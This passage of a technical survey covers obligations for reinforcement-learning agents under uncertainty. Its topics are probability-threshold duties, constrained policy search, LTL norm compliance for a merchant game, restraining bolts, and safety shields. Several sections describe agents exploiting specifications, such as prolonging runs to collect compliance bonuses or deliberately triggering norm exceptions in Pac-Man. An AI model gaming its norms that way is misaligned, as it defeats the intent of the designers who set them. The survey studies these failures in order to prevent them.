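| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P≥0.9(F goal) | yes | yes | yes |
| P≥0.95(F goal) | no | yes | yes |
| P≥0.98(F goal) | no | yes | no |
| P≥0.07(F crash) | yes | no | no |

In the middle column, the duty to reach 0.9 follows from the duty to reach 0.98 by two rules of the logic: equivalent formulas give equivalent obligations, and a duty to ensure both A and B includes a duty to ensure each. Since P≥0.98(F goal) is equivalent to "P≥0.98(F goal) and P≥0.9(F goal)", the stronger duty includes the weaker one. So a threshold inside the formula doesn't make the obligation satisficing. A robot that arrives with probability 0.95 satisfies the weaker formula but still fails in its duty, because it ought to have reached 0.98.

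Under the threshold semantics, the robot need not raise its probability of arriving above 0.95. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) lists "obligatory", "ought", "supererogatory" and "the least one can do" as separate notions in the field. A duty to reach 0.95 resembles "the least one can do", and arriving with probability 0.98 would then be supererogatory, meaning more than duty requires.

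Other logics for uncertain agents also base obligations on the highest expected value. *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (2021) calculates it from the agent's own beliefs, and Cignarale's *From Actions to Obligations* (2026) covers several agents with incomplete information. The Miners' Puzzle, one of Cignarale's applications, shows the appeal of this approach. Ten miners are trapped in one of two shafts, and nobody knows which. Blocking the right shaft against a flood saves all ten, blocking the wrong one saves none, and blocking neither saves nine. The expected numbers of survivors are 5 for blocking either shaft and 9 for blocking neither, so the rescuers ought to block neither. A threshold semantics that accepted any plan giving each miner an even chance of survival would permit all three choices, even though blocking neither requires nothing extra of the rescuers.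 A threshold is therefore too lax when nothing competes with safety. It makes more sense for a robot with a job to do, because requiring the safest policy would prevent the robot from doing the job faster.

### A hidden reward for duty

Makarova and Abbas want the robot to pursue a mission for reward, with a duty limiting how it may do so. To fit this into EAU, they suppose that the duty comes from a second, implicit reward, R_d, and that fulfilling the duty means acting optimally by R_d. The best acceptable policy would then be the one with the most mission reward among those optimal by R_d.

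For this to work, R_d would have to make all the acceptable policies optimal and none of the unacceptable ones. No reward on the warehouse robot's states and actions can do that for a threshold of 0.95. "Slow, slow" and "slow, fast" are both acceptable, so they would have to tie, which means the two speeds are worth the same on the second stretch. But then "fast, fast" would tie with "fast, slow", which is acceptable, so the unacceptable "fast, fast" would be optimal too.

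A value attached to whole histories could single out driving fast twice, but even this fails if the robot may randomise. A robot that tosses a coin to choose between "slow, slow" and "fast, fast" arrives with probability 0.95085, so this policy is acceptable and would have to be optimal. But its value is below optimal, because it is the average of an optimal policy's value and a lower one. Makarova and Abbas object instead that the designer needs a logical criterion to decide which histories are valuable. If the designer already has that criterion, the values seem unnecessary.

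In practice they never construct R_d. Their algorithm works with the formula directly:

$$\max_{\pi}\;V_\pi(s_0)\quad\text{subject to}\quad s_0\models_\pi P_{\ge\lambda}(\Phi\;U\;\Psi)$$

where V is the expected discounted reward from the initial state s₀, and the condition means that the formula is true at s₀ under policy π. This is the constrained problem of the earlier cases with a formula in place of a cost budget, so the duty is satisficing in the algorithm, although it isn't in the logic.

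### Improving a policy one state at a time

The algorithm adapts policy improvement, a standard method that repeatedly changes a policy in one state at a time. It works as follows:

1. Find a starting policy that meets the threshold, by maximising the probability of the required event.
2. Compute the expected reward of the current policy and, for every state s, the probability x(s) that the event happens from there.
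3. In one state, compute the probability Y(s,a) = Σ P(s′ | s,a) x(s′) for each action a, and discard the actions for which it is below λ.
4. Switch to the remaining action with the highest value if this increases the reward. Go on to the next state, and stop when a full pass changes nothing.

The result is at best a local optimum, meaning that no change in a single state raises the reward without breaking the requirement. The warehouse robot can get stuck at such a policy. If it must arrive with probability at least 0.95, it can start from "slow, slow" and first switch to a fast start, which raises its reward from 1.99 to 2.96. Driving fast on the second stretch too would break the requirement, and returning to a slow start would lower the reward. The best deterministic policy, "slow, fast", has a reward of 2.98, but the robot would have to change both speeds at once to reach it.

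This assumes that the program checks the probability of arriving from the start of the run. Step 3 instead checks it from the state where the change happens. At the halfway point, driving fast succeeds with probability 0.96, so the program allows it. The policy becomes "fast, fast", under which the robot arrives with probability only 0.9216. On the next pass the program tries a slow start again, rejects it because it lowers the reward, and stops at an unacceptable policy. Makarova and Abbas state a theorem that the algorithm always ends at an acceptable local optimum, but their proof relies on the check in step 3 to protect the requirement at the initial state. Recomputing x(s₀) before accepting any change fixes this. The check can also be too strict, because it may reject a risky action in a state that the agent rarely reaches.

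Makarova and Abbas tested the algorithm on two MDPs small enough to find the true optimum by trying every policy.

| MDP and requirement | Best acceptable reward | Probability under the best policy | Result without exploration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four states, P≥0.4(F s₃) | 71.05 | 1.00 | optimum found |
| Four states, P≥0.56(¬s₃ U s₂) | 69.98 | 0.56 | optimum found |
| Six-state grid, P≥0.3(F s₂) | 78.71 | 0.50 | stuck at 26.03 |
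| Six-state grid, P≥0.85(¬hazard U goal₂) | 168.42 | 0.90 | stuck at a local optimum |

The constraint binds only in the second row. In the first row, the agent started at a probability of 0.44, just above the threshold, and the search for reward then raised it to 1. In the third row, the algorithm reached only a third of the available reward, on a problem with six states.

To escape local optima, Makarova and Abbas let the program pick a random permitted action with probability ε. The program still got stuck when ε was too low and never settled when it was too high. With the best setting, it found the global optimum of the hazard problem in 42 of 100 runs. In the limit of infinitely many steps, the program is certain to visit the best policy at some point, but Makarova and Abbas concede that this is little more than brute force.

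The local optima come partly from considering only deterministic policies. Makarova and Abbas justify this restriction by noting that an optimal policy can often be deterministic. That is true without a constraint, but the courier had to randomise to meet one. For a single threshold on reaching or avoiding states, linear programming over visit frequencies handles randomised policies and cannot get stuck in a local optimum. It would be the better choice for all four of these requirements unless the designer has a reason to forbid randomness.

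### Why 0.5 and not 0.51?

In pure EAU, the threshold a designer writes down makes no difference to what the robot does. If the optimal policy reaches the goal with probability 0.95, then the robot ought to reach it with probability at least 0.5, at least 0.51 and at least 0.95. The threshold matters once the algorithm uses it as a constraint.

Makarova and Abbas point to component failure rates and an assurance case as sources for the threshold. An assurance case is a documented argument that a system is safe enough for its intended use. Failure rates determine which crash limits are achievable, and they rule out 0.01 for the warehouse robot, but they can't establish that 0.05 is tolerable. At a thousand crossings a year, a limit of 0.05 permits fifty crashes on average. Someone has to decide whether the warehouse can accept that many and justify the decision in the assurance case. The answer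 will depend on how often the robot runs and who might be in its way.

The exact limit may matter less than it seems. If the warehouse robot can't randomise, every crash limit from 0.0496 up to just below 0.0784 leads to the same policy, so it wouldn't matter whether the designer chose 0.05 or 0.06. For the courier, raising the limit from 0.05 to 0.06 gains 0.3 points per run. A designer can use such figures to see how much reward a stricter limit gives up, but choosing the limit by them alone would trade safety for reward, which the limit is supposed to prevent.

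The engineering answer is weakest for robots like the home-care robot that Makarova and Abbas use to motivate their work. That robot should respect private spaces and cultural ideas of decency, and give medication after breakfast except on fasting days. A designer cannot learn from a study of component failures how often the robot may walk in on someone in the shower. That threshold would have to come from another source, such as the wishes of the person who lives there.

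### Thresholds inside thresholds

Makarova and Abbas suggest handling nested formulas as model checkers do, by labelling each state with the inner formulas it satisfies and then treating the labels as facts. This is harder when the policy is still changing. Whether a state satisfies P≥0.95(G ¬crash) depends on what the agent does next, so a change of policy can change the labels. The same policy also has to make both the inner and outer formulas true.

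Ohlmann and colleagues give a small example in which an inner threshold changes the choice of route. The requirement is

$$P_{\ge 7/12}\big(G\;P_{\ge 7/12}(G\,\neg\text{harm})\big)$$

which means that, with probability at least 7/12, the agent only ever visits states from which it has at least a 7/12 chance of staying out of harm. Route A leads with equal probability to a safe place or to a gamble, where the agent has an even chance of harm. Route B leads to a safe place with probability 2/3 and to certain harm otherwise.

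| Route | Probability of avoiding harm | Probability of visiting only states that meet the inner threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| B | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Route A is safer overall, but half its runs pass through the gamble, where the chance of avoiding harm is only 1/2. Route A therefore fails the requirement, while route B meets it. Under the formula, a run is bad if the agent enters a dangerous state, even if no harm follows.

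To find such policies in general, Ohlmann and colleagues turn the global requirement into conditions on single steps. Each state carries a lower bound ν for the probability of each event in the formula, and a mark μ, equal to 1 or 0, for each condition that should be true there. The state may carry the mark for P≥p(ψ) only if the bound for ψ is at least p. For an event of the form G Φ, the bounds must satisfy

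$$\nu(s)\;\le\;\mu(s)\sum_{a,s'}\pi(a\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a)\,\nu(s')$$

where μ(s) is the mark for Φ. So the bound can't exceed the average of the bounds at the next states, and it is zero where Φ lacks its mark. On route A, the gamble has an inner bound of 1/2, which is below 7/12, so it gets no mark and its outer bound is 0. The outer bound for the whole route is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 1/2. Ohlmann and colleagues prove that if these conditions hold at every state the agent can reach, all the bounds and marks are correct.

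The proof covers safe PCTL, whose requirements a run can violate at some point but never finally fulfil. A duty to avoid a crash is in safe PCTL, since P≤0.05(F crash) is equivalent to P≥0.95(G ¬crash). The proof does not cover a duty to reach a goal, because an agent that circles forever could give every state on its loop a bound of 1 on the probability of reaching the goal. Each bound would equal the average of the bounds at the next states, although the agent never arrives.

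Their algorithm handles a smaller fragment, continuing PCTL (CPCTL), which has no "or" and no "at the next step". The courier's rule for the fork, "whenever the courier is at the fork, its crash probability is at most 0.05", falls outside this fragment because it means that either the courier isn't at the fork or the limit holds. The algorithm starts from states where the agent can stay safe for ever and works backwards, collecting the combinations of bounds that some choice of action can support. It stops when the initial state has a combination that meets all the thresholds. The resulting policy stores its current bounds and updates them after each step, much as Gan and Mandal's agent stores a target pair. Without memory the problem is harder in one respect, since it is NP-hard for a single safe PCTL formula when policies are randomised and depend only on the present state.

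Any policy the algorithm returns satisfies the formula. The algorithm is certain to find one if some policy exceeds every threshold, even slightly. If no policy satisfies the formula, the algorithm keeps running, so even after a long wait a designer can't tell whether the requirement is impossible or the search is slow.

In one test, a robot crosses a 7-by-7 grid with a wall down the middle and unsafe edges. The floor is very slippery near the left edge and moderately slippery on the right. Under the inner threshold, the robot must have at least a 0.6 chance of staying off the unsafe edges unless and until it reaches the goal. The best strategy goes up the right-hand corridor. As in the small example, it has a higher average risk of reaching an unsafe edge than a strategy that uses the left corridor, but is less likely to enter a high-risk state.

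A designer may well care about both the overall limit and the nested one, and CPCTL can combine them with "and". In the two-route example, suppose the total probability of harm must also be at most 0.3. Route A still fails the nested requirement, and route B now fails the overall limit because its probability of harm is 1/3. An agent that takes route B 55% of the time and route A otherwise meets both. Its probability of harm is about 0.296, and its probability of staying in states that meet the inner threshold is about 0.592.

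## A merchant who obeys the letter of the norm

Many norms contain no number. "Don't cut down trees", for example, may have exceptions, and another norm may apply once someone has broken it. *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni, 2022) examines whether LTL can direct a learning agent to follow such norms. Its test case is a computer game in which a merchant crosses a forest to sell goods at a market.

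The forest is a grid. The merchant can cut trees for wood and mine rocks for ore, and picking up what it has extracted is a separate action. It earns reward for extracting, picking up and delivering goods. Bandits attack it in two dangerous areas. It can then fight, negotiate by handing over everything it carries, or try to escape, which always fails in this version. Without norms, the best route runs through both dangerous areas, and the merchant fights in each.

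### Why LTL has no operator for "obligatory"

Neufeld and colleagues write O(p|q) for "p is obligatory when q". A state violates this norm if q is true there and p is false, and a run complies with it if the run contains no such state. Suppose LTL had an operator for obligation, so that some formula Ob(p,q) was true of exactly the runs that comply. The proof that no such operator exists has three steps:

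1. Pick an obligation that at least one run complies with. Ob(p,q) is true of that run.
2. The negation, ¬Ob(p,q), must mean "p is not obligatory when q". This is a permission, and no run can violate a permission. Every run therefore complies with it, including the run from step 1.
3. If truth matches compliance, ¬Ob(p,q) is also true of that run. But no run can satisfy both a formula and its negation.

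The proof depends on matching truth with compliance for permissions as well as obligations, and this is where norms and LTL formulas differ. What happens on a run doesn't determine which norms apply to it. If the merchant cuts no trees, the run complies with both a ban on cutting and a permission to cut, although the two can't be in force together.

### Describing the runs that break no norm

LTL can still describe compliant runs. For O(p|q), the formula is G(q → p), which means p is true whenever q is. Neufeld and colleagues call this a compliance specification. It separates acceptable runs from unacceptable ones, as a probability threshold does for policies.

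Exceptions take more work, because LTL has no way for one rule to override another. If the merchant may not pick up wood unless it has none, the designer has to build the exception into the condition and ban picking up wood only when the merchant already carries some. This becomes tedious with many interacting norms, so Neufeld and colleagues automate it. The designer writes the norms in defeasible deontic logic, where a rule holds unless an exception or a stronger rule defeats it. This logic also has rules about what counts as what, such as "picking up wood counts as deforestation". A program then checks every combination of state labels with a theorem prover, and the finished formula excludes those in which something obligatory is not the case. With n labels there are 2ⁿ combinations, but the program only has to run once, before training.

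If the norms concern only states, the formula is true of exactly the runs that comply with them. This isn't guaranteed for norms about actions, because the formula can refer only to state labels. The program therefore has to describe an action by the change it causes, and two different actions can cause the same change.

### One piece of wood

In the first experiment, the merchant must be environmentally friendly. Picking up wood counts as deforestation, but the merchant may do it if it has no wood yet. The program produces a formula equivalent to

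$$G\big((\text{at wood}\wedge\text{has wood})\rightarrow\neg X\,\text{collected}\big)$$

where X means "at the next step" and "collected" labels a cell whose goods the merchant has just picked up. On the best run that satisfies this formula, the merchant brings one piece of wood to market. It also cuts down a tree whose wood it has to leave behind, because cutting alone earns a small reward.

That behavior isn't environmentally friendly, but it follows from the designer's decision to count only picking up wood as deforestation. The merchant behaves the same way under a method that doesn't use LTL, so LTL isn't the cause. In a second version of the norms, cutting also counts as deforestation, and the merchant cuts only one tree.

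The second version does reveal a problem with LTL. The formula describes cutting as a change from a state with a tree to a state with wood. If loose wood lay in a cell next to a tree, a merchant already carrying wood could not walk from the tree to that cell, because the formula would count that step as cutting.

### Avoid danger, but negotiate if attacked

In the second experiment, the merchant must be a pacifist, which means it must keep out of dangerous areas and negotiate if it is in one. The duty to negotiate is a contrary-to-duty obligation, since it applies only once the merchant has broken the duty to keep out. The merchant must cross the first dangerous area to reach the market, but it can go around the second if it gives up some goods on the way. Neufeld and colleagues therefore want it to hand over its goods in the first area and avoid the second.

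Neufeld and colleagues define two kinds of compliance, and neither leads to this behaviour. Under full compliance, a run may not break any norm. The merchant then never enters a dangerous area, so the duty to negotiate never applies, and the formula reduces to G ¬danger. This traps the merchant at home. Under weak compliance, a run may break a norm if it complies with the contrary-to-duty obligation attached to that norm. They prove that the original norm then has no effect, except in special cases where other norms depend on it. The best run goes through both dangerous areas, because the merchant only has to negotiate in each.

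| Run | Dangerous areas entered | Failures to negotiate | Full compliance | Weak compliance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stays at home | 0 | 0 | yes | yes |
| Crosses one area, negotiates (intended) | 1 | 0 | no | yes |
| Crosses both, negotiates | 2 | 0 | no | yes |
| Crosses one area, fights | 1 | 1 | no | no |
| Crosses both, fights | 2 | 2 | no | no |

A formula is either true or false of a run, so it can't rank violations by severity. Under full compliance, the last four runs are equally bad, and under weak compliance, the first three are equally good. The optimiser breaks these ties by reward, which favours the route through both areas. If the merchant had to leave home, every run would violate G ¬danger, and maximising reward would again lead it to fight in both areas. The courier was likewise free to maximise reward after its first crash.

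A probability threshold wouldn't help. Every policy that reaches the market enters a dangerous area with probability 1, so any limit below 1 keeps the merchant at home. A designer who knew the map could write a formula that bans only the second area, but would need a new formula for each map.

Weak compliance in effect turns the duty to negotiate into an exception to the duty to keep out. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter, 2023) explains how an exception differs from a duty that applies after a breach, using the example of a cottage that must not have a fence, but whose fence must be white if it has one. A white fence is better than one of another colour, but there still shouldn't be a fence. Neufeld and colleagues accept weak compliance for some legal duties where compensation makes up for a breach, but reject it for "if you kill, you ought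 to kill gently", which should not permit gentle killings.

Neufeld and colleagues produced all the LTL results by choosing the best paths by hand from those that satisfied the formulas, without training an agent. They also did not run a shield, because the tool for building one was still under development. On a small map with no randomness, choosing by hand is enough to show which run an ideal optimiser would pick, but it doesn't test whether an agent could learn to follow the formulas.

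### Choosing the lesser evil

A normative supervisor, a program that filters a trained agent's actions at every step, was the method that did produce the intended path. *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving* (Neufeld, 2024) describes a supervisor that passes the current state and the norms to a theorem prover and removes the actions that would break a norm. The agent then takes whichever remaining action has the highest expected reward. The supervisor is therefore satisficing as long as compliance is possible. If every action breaks a norm, it minimises violations by keeping the actions that conflict with the fewest norms.

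In the first dangerous area, fighting breaks two norms and negotiating breaks only one, so the supervisor makes the merchant negotiate. At the turning to the second area, the supervisor blocks the step into danger because another step is available.

The supervisor doesn't plan ahead. In Neufeld's example, a self-driving car reaches the end of a one-way street, where the road ahead is private and the car may not enter it. The car breaks a rule whether it drives on or reverses, but it could have avoided this by taking another route from the start. Neufeld also trained the agent on the norms so that it could take them into account when planning. Each step that breaks any norm has a cost of 1, and the agent puts reducing this cost ahead of earning reward.

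The trained merchant took the intended route but fought the bandits in the first area, because fighting and negotiating there both have a cost of 1 and fighting earns more reward. Neufeld got the merchant to negotiate by adding a count of the norms that each action breaks. The merchant now keeps the actions with the lowest expected number of steps in violation, narrows these to the ones that break the fewest norms at the current step, and then compares rewards.

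On another map, Neufeld placed four dangerous areas so that a merchant who avoided the second would have to cross two more. The trained merchant entered the second area voluntarily. A supervisor that looked only one step ahead would have blocked that step and led the merchant into more violations. One weakness of Neufeld's method is that it plans by counting steps in violation, so it ranks a single step that breaks three norms above two steps that break one norm each.

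### Rewarding compliance and punishing violations

Another repair, the restraining bolt, uses LTL but gives each norm its own reward. Giuseppe De Giacomo and colleagues introduced it in 2019. The agent gets a bonus when its run so far satisfies a formula. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) shows why this can go wrong with conditional norms. The formula G(at tree → ¬cut) is true at every step until the merchant cuts a tree, even if there are no trees nearby. The merchant therefore keeps getting the bonus until then, which gives it a reason to make the run longer.

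In the paper's example, the merchant starts in a dangerous area, with a rock and a tree between it and the market. It earns 50 points for each item it extracts and 100 for each item it delivers. It can also stay and keep trying to escape, but after 15 attempts the damage ends the run and it loses 50 points. The table shows the values of three policies with a discount factor of 0.9 and a bonus of r per step.

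| What the merchant does | Value from the game | Value from the bonus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leaves the tree alone and sells the ore | 75.4 | 6.51r |
| Cuts the tree and sells both wood and ore | 143.0 | 5.86r |
| Stays with the bandits until the run ends | −10.3 | 7.94r |

The first policy beats the second only if the bonus r is above 103.1, and it beats the third only if r is below 60.0. No bonus meets both conditions, so the merchant either cuts the tree or stays with the bandits.

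The second row assumes that the merchant loses only one step's bonus by cutting the tree. But once a run has broken a G formula, the formula stays false, so by the bolt's definition the merchant should lose the bonus on every later step. The lower limit on r then falls to about 22, and any bonus between that and 60 would be suitable. So this example doesn't prove that no bonus can work. The incentive to prolong a run is still real, since Neufeld and colleagues saw their agents get stuck in cycles.

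Their alternative, the normative restraining bolt, punishes violations instead of rewarding compliance, so a merchant gains nothing by waiting while no norm applies to it. The formula for O(p|q) becomes F(q ∧ ¬p), which is true once the merchant has broken the norm. If an exception applies, a bonus of the same size cancels the penalty.

An F formula stays true once it becomes true, so a second violation would normally make no difference. The automaton that tracks the formula therefore resets after each violation, so that each one brings a new penalty. Neufeld and colleagues note that without the reset, the merchant would have gone through the second dangerous area too.

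For the pacifist merchant, Neufeld and colleagues set a penalty of 5 for being in danger and 120 for failing to negotiate. They also made the merchant keep moving towards the market so that it couldn't stay at home. After 5,000 training runs, it handed over its goods in the first area and went around the second. The separate penalties let it distinguish between violations that the LTL formulas had treated alike. But the penalties were found by trial and error, and if they were too small for the rewards on a new map, the merchant could accept them and keep breaking the norm.

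### Norms in order of importance

*Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025) introduces ordered normative restraining bolts. The designer ranks the norms, and a program calculates the penalties, which replaces setting them by trial and error. The method aims for a policy that minimises expected violations of the first norm, then minimises expected violations of the second among the remaining policies, and so on. Reward matters only for choosing between policies that tie on every norm.

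The program first lists the policies that are best for some choice of penalties. For each policy π, it records a vector V^π that contains the negative of its expected discounted violations of each norm, followed by its expected reward. If π* is the policy that the ranking favours, the program finds the smallest penalties r₁ to r_N that make π* win:

$$\min\; r_1+\dots+r_N\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\cdot V^{\pi^*}\ge w\cdot V^{\pi}+\varepsilon\;\text{ for every other listed }\pi,\qquad w=(r_1,\dots,r_N,1)$$

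Here ε is a small positive margin. For example, if the best route around a dangerous area earned 100 points and the route through it earned 150, the penalty for entering would have to be just over 50. Neufeld and colleagues prove that any policy optimal under the calculated penalties minimises violations in the designer's order.

The merchant's designer wants as few violations as possible, and a large enough penalty can achieve that. No fixed penalty could achieve what the courier's designer wanted, because the courier was meant to take the shortcut on exactly a quarter of its runs.

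Three case studies test the method:

- **Conflicting norms.** The merchant's first duty is to reach the market before sunset, and its second is to avoid danger. With only the second duty, it circles near its home until time runs out. With both, it crosses the first dangerous area, avoids the second and arrives on time.
- **A contrary-to-duty obligation.** For the pacifist merchant, the program calculates penalties of 2.9 for being in danger and 67.7 for failing to negotiate, in place of the earlier 5 and 120. The merchant again behaves as intended.
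- **A change of norms.** The merchant may not cut trees, but after 15 steps it receives permission to cut one if it has no wood. It leaves the first tree alone, cuts the second and cuts no more after that.

In the first case study, the penalty is 15.5 for missing the sunset deadline and 57.5 for entering danger, even though the sunset norm is more important. A penalty only has to outweigh the reward for breaking the norm. The merchant already earns reward by reaching the market, so the sunset norm needs a smaller penalty.

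Calculating these two penalties took about two and a half hours on a map of this size. The number of policies to consider can grow exponentially with the number of states, and the training method stores a separate value for every state and action, so it can't handle large environments.

The guarantee also applies to discounted violations. With a discount factor of 0.9, two violations seven steps from now count as 0.96 of a violation, so the merchant would prefer them to one violation now.

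A compliance specification requires a run that is good enough. The ordered method requires the highest-ranked policy, so it is no longer satisficing. The merchant may not commit even one avoidable violation, however much reward the violation would bring. If some policy breaks no norms, the two approaches accept the same policies, because the minimum number of violations is zero. They differ when every policy breaks a norm, or when chance makes a small risk of breaking one hard to avoid. A designer could make the requirement satisficing again by giving each norm a budget of expected violations, as in a constrained MDP.

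### Vegan Pac-Man

Chance plays a larger part in *Pac-Man*, where the player eats pellets in a maze while ghosts move at random. After Pac-Man eats a special pellet, the ghosts become scared for a while and it can eat them for extra points. Vegan Pac-Man is forbidden to eat them. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, trained agents on a small version with one ghost and tested each for 1,000 games.

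| Agent | Ghosts eaten per game | Games won | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on reward only | 0.851 | 68.5% | 442 |
| Trained on reward and the norm | 0.142 | 82.0% | 434 |
| Trained on reward only, with supervisor | 0 | 46.6% | 25 |
| Trained on both, with supervisor | 0.001 | 86.3% | 448 |

The supervisor stopped the first agent from eating ghosts but made it play much worse, because the agent had never learned to plan around the ban. An agent trained on the norm, with no supervisor, ate 142 ghosts in 1,000 games. Adding the supervisor cut this to one, so nearly all the violations were avoidable and training had not found the policy with the fewest violations. Proofs about optimal policies don't apply to an agent whose learned policy isn't optimal.

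In a larger maze with two ghosts, Neufeld tried an agent that put the norm strictly ahead of reward. It stayed where it started, since it couldn't eat a ghost there. Its training method, thresholded lexicographic Q-learning, is designed for good-enough requirements, so it treats all values above a chosen threshold as equal. But Neufeld set the threshold at zero expected violations, the best possible value, so the agent could not accept even a small risk. Another agent, which weighed violations against reward, ate 34 ghosts in 1,000 games and won 92% of them, while an agent trained only on reward ate about 1,670 and won 91%.

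The agent can't avoid some violations. Hatschka and colleagues describe two such situations: Pac-Man and a ghost can reach a special pellet at the same moment, or two scared ghosts can trap Pac-Man between them. They built a supervisor that uses a different reasoning program, and under it their agent ate 31 ghosts in 1,000 games, compared with 43 under the original supervisor.

### Creating an exception on purpose

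Counting violations doesn't help if the agent can create a situation in which the forbidden action is allowed. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, calls this norm avoidance. In one example, Pac-Man may not eat ghosts, except to protect itself from an orange ghost next to it. Eating ghosts earns extra points, so an agent that maximises reward has a reason to walk up to orange ghosts and eat them. Alcaraz compares this to people who adopted dogs during the COVID-19 lockdowns so they would be allowed outside.

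The merchant is also permitted to take wood when it has none, which creates a similar loophole. If unloading carried no penalty, the merchant could drop its wood before each tree and cut them all with permission. The later versions of the game happen to discourage this, because they penalize the merchant for unloading anywhere but the market.

An agent can use an exception without avoiding the norm. Alcaraz holds that the agent shouldn't trigger the exception itself unless it has to do so to reach some other legitimate goal. Even if something else triggers the exception, the agent should still follow the norm when it can reach its goal that way. An ordinary count of violations can't enforce this, because it gives the same score to an agent that obeys the norm and one that has arranged an exception. Alcaraz therefore has the agent learn two values for each norm: one for whether it will act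 against what the norm requires, and one for whether an exception will apply at any point. The second value doesn't depend on how long the exception lasts, so taking a longer route doesn't count more against the agent.

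## Blocking actions at run time when the environment is known

A shield enforces a safety requirement by removing actions just before the agent can take them, as the supervisor did to make the merchant negotiate. It checks each proposed action against a model of the environment, so it needs no access to the agent's policy and works however the agent was trained. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) tests several shields on simulated agents that cross a slippery corridor, deliver goods by drone or manage a battery. A good shield should keep the probability of a bad event within the threshold and otherwise leave the agent alone. Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can fully do both in every environment, unless the threshold is 0 or 1.

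### The classical shield

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues designed the now-classical shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), for requirements that allow no risk. The designer supplies an LTL formula, such as G ¬crash, and a rough model of the environment, which need only list the possible outcomes of each action, not their probabilities.

A program then treats the environment as an opponent in a game. It starts with the unsafe states and adds every state from which the environment can force the agent into one of them. It repeats this with the enlarged set until there is nothing left to add. The agent can stay safe forever from any state outside the final set. The shield allows an action only if every state it could lead to is outside that set.

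One of their examples is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. Up to 1 litre flows out each second, and 1 to 2 litres flow in while the valve is open. Once the valve opens or closes, it must stay that way for three seconds. The shield therefore stops the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, since three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres. When the level is low, it keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres, because three seconds with the valve closed could drain 3 litres. Between these levels, the agent can learn which filling pattern uses the least energy.

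A shield can act before or after the agent chooses. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-shield checks the agent's choice, passes it on if it is safe and replaces it if it isn't. The agent needs no information about a post-shield, so a designer can add one to a finished agent.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that an agent behind their shield never violates the formula, as long as the model covers everything the environment can do. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as the model allows. Heck and colleagues express this second property in terms of policies, calling a shield fully permissive if it leaves every acceptable policy unchanged. For a threshold of 0, the classical shield is both safe and fully permissive, so the requirement it enforces is purely satisficing.

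The classical shield is less useful when every action has some risk. The warehouse robot can skid at either speed, so it has no safe action and the game has no solution. Heck and colleagues therefore extend the shield to allow the actions with the lowest achievable risk. The robot then drives slowly on both stretches and crashes with probability 0.0199, although the designer would accept 0.05.

### Blocking actions much riskier than the safest

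Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, proposed a more permissive rule. For each action a in state s, a program computes the risk ρ(s,a), which is the lowest crash probability the agent can still achieve after taking that action. The δ-shield allows the action if

$$\delta\cdot\rho(s,a)\;\le\;\min_{a'}\rho(s,a')$$

With δ = 1, the agent may take only the safest actions. With δ = 0.5, it may take actions with up to twice the lowest risk, and with δ = 0, it may take any action. Jansen and colleagues set the limit relative to the lowest risk because a fixed limit on ρ could leave the agent with no permitted action in a dangerous state. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which computes its shield from a learned model, uses a fixed limit but permits actions close to the safest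 when no action meets it.

If the safest action has no risk, the ratio blocks every risky action for any δ above 0, so the courier could never take the shortcut. Heck and colleagues also test an additive version, which instead allows actions whose risk exceeds the lowest by no more than a fixed amount.

Neither version guarantees an overall threshold, because ρ is calculated as if the agent will act as safely as possible from then on. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a series of bad choices can still lead to a violation with high probability. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that takes four steps. At each step it can choose action A, which is safe, or action B, which leads to a bad state with probability 0.1. The probability of reaching a bad state over all four steps must not exceed 0.1, so the agent may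 choose B only once. But a shield that checks only the present state would allow B every time, since the agent could always choose A afterwards. An agent that chose B at all four steps would reach a bad state with probability 0.34.

### Two rooms

The shield could solve this problem by remembering whether the agent has already chosen B, but Heck and colleagues show that memory isn't always enough. In their example, a fair coin sends the agent into one of two rooms. Each room has a safe action and a fatal one, and the threshold for the probability of dying is 0.5.

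| Action in room 1 | Action in room 2 | Probability of dying | Acceptable? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| safe | safe | 0 | yes |
| fatal | safe | 0.5 | yes |
| safe | fatal | 0.5 | yes |
| fatal | fatal | 1 | no |

Suppose some shield is both safe and fully permissive, and an agent in room 1 proposes the fatal action. The shield must allow it, because the agent may be following the acceptable policy in the second row. It must likewise allow the fatal action in room 2, because the agent may be following the acceptable policy in the third row. But then if an agent proposes the fatal action in both rooms, the shield blocks neither action, and the agent dies with probability 1. The shield is therefore not safe, which contradicts the assumption.

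Whether an action in one room is acceptable depends on what the agent would have done in the other. But the shield's only inputs are the history of the current run and the proposed action, and no run includes both rooms. If the designer could read the agent's whole policy, a program could compute the agent's probability of dying directly.

Heck and colleagues extend the proof to every threshold strictly between 0 and 1 by adding a random step before the coin toss. For a threshold of 0.1, for example, the agent could reach the coin toss on 20% of runs and finish safely on the other 80%. For a threshold of 0.9, it would die on that 80% instead. The argument fails at 0 because the fatal action is unacceptable in either room, whatever the agent does in the other. At 1, every policy is acceptable, so a shield that never interferes is both safe and fully permissive.

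### Optimistic and pessimistic shields

The theorem means that some environments have no ideal shield, so a designer has to give up some safety or some permissiveness there. Heck and colleagues define one shield for each choice. Both keep a running total over the current run, but they are based on opposite assumptions about the branches the run didn't take.

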